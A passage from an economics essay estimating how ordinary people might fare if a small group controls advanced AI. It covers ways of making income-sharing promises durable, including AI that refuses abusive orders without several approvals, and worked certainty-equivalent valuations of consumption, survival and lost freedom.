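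Any of these taxes would probably last longer than the payments it was meant to fund, because a government would lose revenue by abolishing the tax but would have more to spend on other things if it kept the tax and stopped paying citizens.

The Intelligence Curse argues for preventing any one person or group from monopolizing advanced AI. One way would be to build AI systems that refuse certain orders, such as to cancel an election or stop everyone's income, unless several independent people approve.

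Suppose there are five such people, four of them must agree, and each has a 10 percent chance in any year of going along with an abusive order. If they decide independently, the chance that at least four agree is

5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00046

or about 1 in 2,200 a year. If one president appoints all five and they always vote together, it is back to 1 in 10.

The rule should let payments go out automatically and require approval only to stop them. If every payment needed four signatures, any two signers could cut off everyone's income by not signing. Alaska's dividend now depends on approval in a similar way. People used to think it would be paid unless someone changed the law, but since a court ruling, it is paid only if the legislature votes for it.

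Nobody has tried this with an army or a national payments system. It would fail if the rulers could retrain the AI or build another that obeyed only them, so the people who share the right to authorize would also need some control over the chips.

| Device | Who could cancel it | What canceling would cost them | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Whoever controls the budget | Votes, while elections matter, and then almost nothing | Payments grow more slowly than output, or politicians set them year by year |
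| Public shares | The government, or whoever controls the companies | Lawsuits and lost investment, while courts and investors are independent | Companies issue cheap new shares to insiders or move profits elsewhere |
| Taxes on AI use or hardware | Lawmakers, or a stronger country using tariffs | Lost revenue if they end the tax, but nothing if they only stop sharing it | More AI runs on private machines, or the money goes to other uses |
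| Divided right to authorize | Enough of the people who share it, or anyone who can replace the AI | Winning over several independent people, or seizing the chips | One person fills all the posts, or emergency exceptions become routine |

### What a promise is worth

If rulers break a promise, people fall back on whatever the rulers would have given anyway. So

average income = chance the promise lasts × amount promised + chance it fails × what rulers would give anyway

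Suppose the promise is 10 percent of output, and output is 100 times today's. Each person should then get $144,000 a year. If the promise fails, each gets $4,300, the earlier estimate for rulers who want comfort and are about as generous as today's foreign aid donors.

| Yearly chance that rulers break the promise | Chance it lasts 30 years | Average income per person after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
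| 1% | 74% | $108,000 |
| 3% | 40% | $60,000 |
| 10% | 4% | $10,000 |
| 30% | Almost none | $4,300 |

Alaska followed its dividend formula for 34 payments and broke it on the 35th, which suggests that the chance of a broken promise is about 3 percent a year where people can still vote. That is a single case, and the state kept paying part of the dividend. For rulers whom nobody can remove, 10 percent seems a reasonable guess. Oman's long record of keeping up services suggests a lower figure, but its rulers still needed soldiers and officials. If the right to authorize were divided among people who stayed independent, the figure might fall to 1 percent.

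If the promise has a 10 percent chance of being broken each year, people would most likely be living on $4,300. The average is $10,000, but more than half of that comes from the 4 percent chance that they still get the full $144,000.

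## Putting the estimates into one number

Average income can hide how most people would live, and it doesn't count the people who died or measure whether the survivors are free. Economists who weigh the benefits of AI against its dangers still need a single value for such a future, one that better combines consumption, security and freedom.

### What growth-risk models leave out

Growth-risk models compare the extra consumption that AI could bring with the chance that it causes a catastrophe. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. That ratio rises as they get richer, because extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose. Jones's rule is to keep using the AI until the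 ratio reaches ten, when the loss from a 1 percent risk of death equals the gain from 10 percent more consumption. With logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of consumption is worth the same, that takes 40 years. Over that time, consumption grows 55-fold and the cumulative chance of extinction is about one in three. If extra consumption loses its value faster, with a risk aversion coefficient of 2 instead of the 1 implied by logarithmic utility, society should stop after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction.

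Everyone in Jones's model either dies or consumes the average. The model has no outcome in which people survive but consume much less than the average under rulers they cannot influence.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for more outcomes. They define "doom" as extinction or permanent disempowerment, which happens if AI takes control and its goals are wrong from the start or go wrong later. The model assigns no existential risk to outcomes where humans keep control of the AI, whichever humans they are. Those outcomes have a combined 70 percent chance in one of the paper's illustrative scenarios. They would include both a dictator with an obedient robot army and a democracy that shared its wealth. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that they leave out deliberate misuse by people. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, defines catastrophe as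 an irreversible loss of human control, which also would not cover the dictator. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* treats rule by a small group as a danger in its own right, because it could strip most people of political power and allow abuse on a large scale.

### A worked valuation

The chances in this example are illustrative, but the amounts are roughly in line with earlier estimates. For instance, $30,000 is close to what rulers with an altruism weight of 0.02 would provide if output were 100 times today's, and $1,500 is a little more than a bare living. The 10 percent chance of death lies between the earlier estimates of 3 percent under secure rulers and 20 percent under rivals short of land.

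Utility here is ln(c/500), where c is yearly consumption in dollars. Death has a utility of zero, and so does living on $500 a year, so the formula treats anyone living on less than that as worse off than dead.

| Outcome | Chance | Yearly consumption | Utility | Chance × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous support | 35% | $100,000 | 5.30 | 1.85 |
| Moderate support | 35% | $30,000 | 4.09 | 1.43 |
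| Neglect | 20% | $1,500 | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| Death | 10% | None | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 3.51 |

Mean consumption is about $45,800, if the dead count as consuming nothing. To find the certainty-equivalent consumption, the guaranteed amount that is as good as this gamble, we reverse the formula:

500 × e^3.507 ≈ $16,700

The guaranteed amount is much lower than the mean because a person who gets $100,000 doesn't gain enough to make up for another person's neglect or death.

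The next table varies the chances of neglect and death and splits the remaining probability equally between the two better outcomes. The last column uses a greater aversion to low consumption (a coefficient of 2). Utility is then 1 − 500/c, so $500 a year still counts the same as death.

| Chance of neglect | Chance of death | Mean consumption | Certainty equivalent, logarithmic | Certainty equivalent, greater aversion |
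|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | $45,800 | $16,700 | $2,900 |
| 10% | 10% | $52,200 | $23,900 | $3,500 |
| 40% | 10% | $33,100 | $8,100 | $2,100 |
| 20% | 5% | $49,100 | $21,100 | $4,000 |
| 20% | 20% | $39,300 | $10,400 | $1,800 |
| 10% | 5% | $55,400 | $30,200 | $5,400 |
| 40% | 20% | $26,600 | $5,100 | $1,500 |

Doubling the chances of both neglect and death cuts the mean by 42 percent and the logarithmic certainty equivalent by 70 percent. Making the best outcome ten times richer, at $1 million per person, would raise the logarithmic certainty equivalent from $16,700 to $37,300. With greater risk aversion, it would add less than $30, and no amount of wealth in the two better outcomes could raise the certainty equivalent above $3,000. Anyone trying to improve the estimate should therefore spend more time on those chances than on how rich people might be in the best outcome.

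Those chances are hard to estimate. Herd's figure of 1 to 10 percent leaves out indifferent rulers, and *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* warns that people willing to seize power are probably much less kind than average.

### Using the value in a growth-risk model

Suppose that, in a model, AI has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction, a 65 percent chance of leading to a democracy in which everyone consumes $100,000, and a 30 percent chance of leading to rule by a small group. Counting rule by a small group as a success gives a certainty equivalent of about $76,700. Counting it as extinction gives $15,700, and assigning it the utility of 3.51 from the worked example gives $44,800.

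Dividing that utility by the good outcome's gives 3.51/5.30, or 66 percent of the way from extinction to $100,000 for everyone. The fraction depends heavily on the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. Jones sets that level indirectly, by choosing the utility formula so that an average American, who consumes $40,000, values a year of life at six times that amount. The table applies both Jones's method and the simpler $500 assumption to the worked example.

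| Utility formula | Consumption no better than death | Certainty equivalent | Value relative to $100,000 for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $500 | $16,700 | 66% |
| Logarithmic, matched to Jones | $99 | $14,200 | 72% |
| Greater aversion | $500 | $2,900 | 83% |
| Greater aversion, matched to Jones | $5,700 | $6,000 | 5% |

In the third row, the certainty equivalent is low but the relative value is high. With that formula, $1,500 a year provides two-thirds of the maximum possible utility, so even neglect is far better than extinction. A dollar figure from one formula therefore can't be used in a model with a different formula.

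The last row is unsuitable for this purpose. Under its formula, living on less than $5,700 a year is worse than death, but many people now live on less than that and few of them would agree. Neglect at $1,500 comes out much worse than death, so killing the neglected would count as an improvement. Jones used the formula for people who start with American incomes and get richer, where this problem doesn't arise.

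A model should also separate deaths under bad rulers from human extinction. Jones treats the death of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, since each person's risk is the same in both cases, but notes that many people feel the two are different. Andrew Leigh argues in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that extinction is more than a very large economic shock because it also ends all future welfare. If a tenth of the population dies, the survivors can still have children, and those children might live under better rulers.

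### Putting a price on lost freedom

So far, the certainty equivalent covers only consumption and survival. One way to include freedom is to estimate the percentage of consumption people would give up to keep it, and reduce the value of each outcome accordingly.

In *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023) asked roughly 2,000 people each in Brazil, France and the United States to compare pairs of imaginary societies. The societies differed at random in the respondent's own income, whether there were free elections, and several other features. By their estimate, people would give up free elections only for extra income worth 168 percent of their country's average in Brazil, 219 percent in the United States and 236 percent in France. But the incomes on offer ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the average, so these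 figures assume that the pattern in people's choices continues far beyond that range.

A larger study by the same researchers, *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026), covered eight countries and offered incomes of up to 2.8 times the average. The median American wanted 119 percent of average income. The researchers also calculated this figure differently, so the fact that it is lower doesn't show that Americans came to care less about elections.

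An American on an average income who wants 119 percent more would be as well off with $219 and no elections as with $100 and elections. Losing elections is then like losing 54 percent of consumption:

share of consumption lost = extra income wanted / (100% + extra income wanted)

The table applies this formula to the study's medians. Under the earlier estimate, people have only a 1 percent chance of being able to remove their rulers, so the last column assumes that every survivor in the worked example has lost free elections.

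| Country | Extra income wanted, as a share of the average | Equivalent loss of consumption | Certainty equivalent in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 170% | 63% | $6,800 |
| United States | 119% | 54% | $8,200 |
| Mexico | 90% | 47% | $9,400 |
| South Africa | 80% | 44% | $9,800 |
| Philippines | 67% | 40% | $10,500 |
| India (cities) | 46% | 32% | $11,900 |
| Singapore | 41% | 29% | $12,200 |
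| China (cities) | 27% | 21% | $13,400 |

The 2026 study gives some support for using a percentage. Elections influenced people's choices about equally at low and high imaginary incomes, but people with higher incomes wanted more money to give up elections. We would expect this if living without elections were like losing a fixed share of consumption.

These prices cover only elections, not privacy, free speech or the freedom to leave. Respondents also valued safety highly. Going from a society where people are often afraid to walk alone at night to one where they rarely are was worth roughly one average income to them. The worked example counts deaths but not the fear survivors might live with.

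Research on American slavery gives some idea of how much people lose when their freedom is restricted more severely. *The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu, 2025) estimates that enslaved workers would have needed 1,192 percent more pay to agree to the work they were forced to do. The paper calls this a lower bound because it leaves out violence and abuse. Much of it reflects forced effort and stolen earnings, which matter less if rulers don't want people's labor. But being able to choose where to live and what work to do was worth as much as a 55 percent raise, so losing that freedom corresponds to losing 35 percent of consumption. That is within the range of the survey results for elections.

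### Freedom as a separate minimum

Some losses are too large to express as a percentage of consumption. *One Giant Leap* (Hornbeck and Logan, 2025) puts the cost of enslavement at $100 to $420 per person a year in 1860, when free farm families in the South earned about $40 per person. The lower figure is based on the extra pay freed people wanted for working in gangs, as they had under slavery, and the higher one on how much people want to be paid to accept a small risk of death. Nobody can give up $420 out of an income of $40, and Hornbeck and Logan stress that the higher figure is not a sum for which someone would agree to be enslaved. Allen and colleagues make a similar point by quoting Martin Luther King Jr., who said that "no amount of gold" could make up for what Black Americans had suffered.

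The alternative is to set a minimum level of freedom and report the chance of reaching it alongside the certainty equivalent. If the minimum is the freedom to speak and to leave the country, the earlier estimates of 30 and 28 percent mean at most 28 percent of survivors would have both. With a 10 percent chance of death, the result would be "$16,700 a year, with at most a 25 percent chance of the minimum freedoms." If the minimum includes being able to remove the rulers, the chance falls below 1 percent. Gan's growth-risk model similarly reports the risk of catastrophe separately from the value of AI services.

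The surveys partly support both approaches. In Argentina and the United States, whether a society had elections predicted people's choices better than any other feature, including their own income. This suggests that for some people elections are close to a requirement. But when only one society in a pair had elections, Argentinians still chose the one without them about a quarter of the time, and Americans more than a third. A strict minimum would misrepresent those people. It would also put a rich, unfree country in the same category as one where people were unfree and starving.

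Putting a price on freedom can mislead too, because people who name the income they would want for giving up elections are imagining a trade they could refuse, and the excluded population would have no such choice. A price also implies that enough wealth can make up for any loss of freedom, which would suit rulers who wanted to justify taking freedom away. It seems best to use a price in models that need a single number and to publish the probability that people have the minimum freedoms next to it, so that readers who reject the price can still use the rest of the estimate.

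### Common errors

Some forecasts measure living standards by output per person. If output grew a hundredfold, an equal split would give everyone $1.44 million a year, but rulers with an altruism weight of 0.003 would provide only $4,300. A forecast that stays the same whoever controls the AI probably treats output per person as what people receive. Health forecasts can be wrong for the same reason. In Jones's model, with a coefficient of 2, society should accept a one-time extinction risk of 4.9 percent for much faster growth, but 29 percent if AI also halves the death rate. The excluded population's death rate would fall only if the rulers shared the medicine.

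Using the average oil state as the forecast hides the worst outcomes, because the average of Oman and Equatorial Guinea matches neither country. In the worked example, replacing the four outcomes with their mean would raise the value from $16,700 to $45,800. A forecast is suspect if it gives a single figure with no range or leaves out whether the rulers face any threat.

Forecasters can also count the same risk twice. The earlier estimate for rival rulers short of land was a 30 percent chance of neglect, which would kill half of the people it affected. Those deaths are already part of the 20 percent total risk of death, so entering 30 percent for neglect and 20 percent for death counts 15 percent of the population twice. The entry for neglect should be 15 percent, which covers only the survivors. Forecasters can make the same mistake with freedom. People in the surveys knew what income each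 society offered, so the price they put on elections should mostly reflect elections themselves. Raising that price because people without a vote tend to end up poor would count their poverty again.

Treating countries as independent makes the world's future look too predictable. Suppose each of 200 countries has a 10 percent chance of getting rulers who let people starve. If the countries are independent, about 20 will have such rulers, and the chance of more than 40 is less than 1 in 10,000. If one group rules them all, there is a 10 percent chance that people starve in all 200, with nowhere to flee and no other government to send food. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how one country could gain that much power. If growth keeps speeding up, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger, even if every country follows the same growth path. Forecasters who give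 a very narrow range for the whole world have usually ignored such links between countries.

Finally, an estimate may leave out people abroad. If the United States paid each of its residents $100,000 a year from AI income while everyone else lived on $1,500, a study of Americans would report $100,000. But Americans are about 4 percent of humanity, so for someone who didn't know where they would be born, the certainty equivalent would be about $1,800. An estimate for "everyone" has this error if it divides a national income by a national population.
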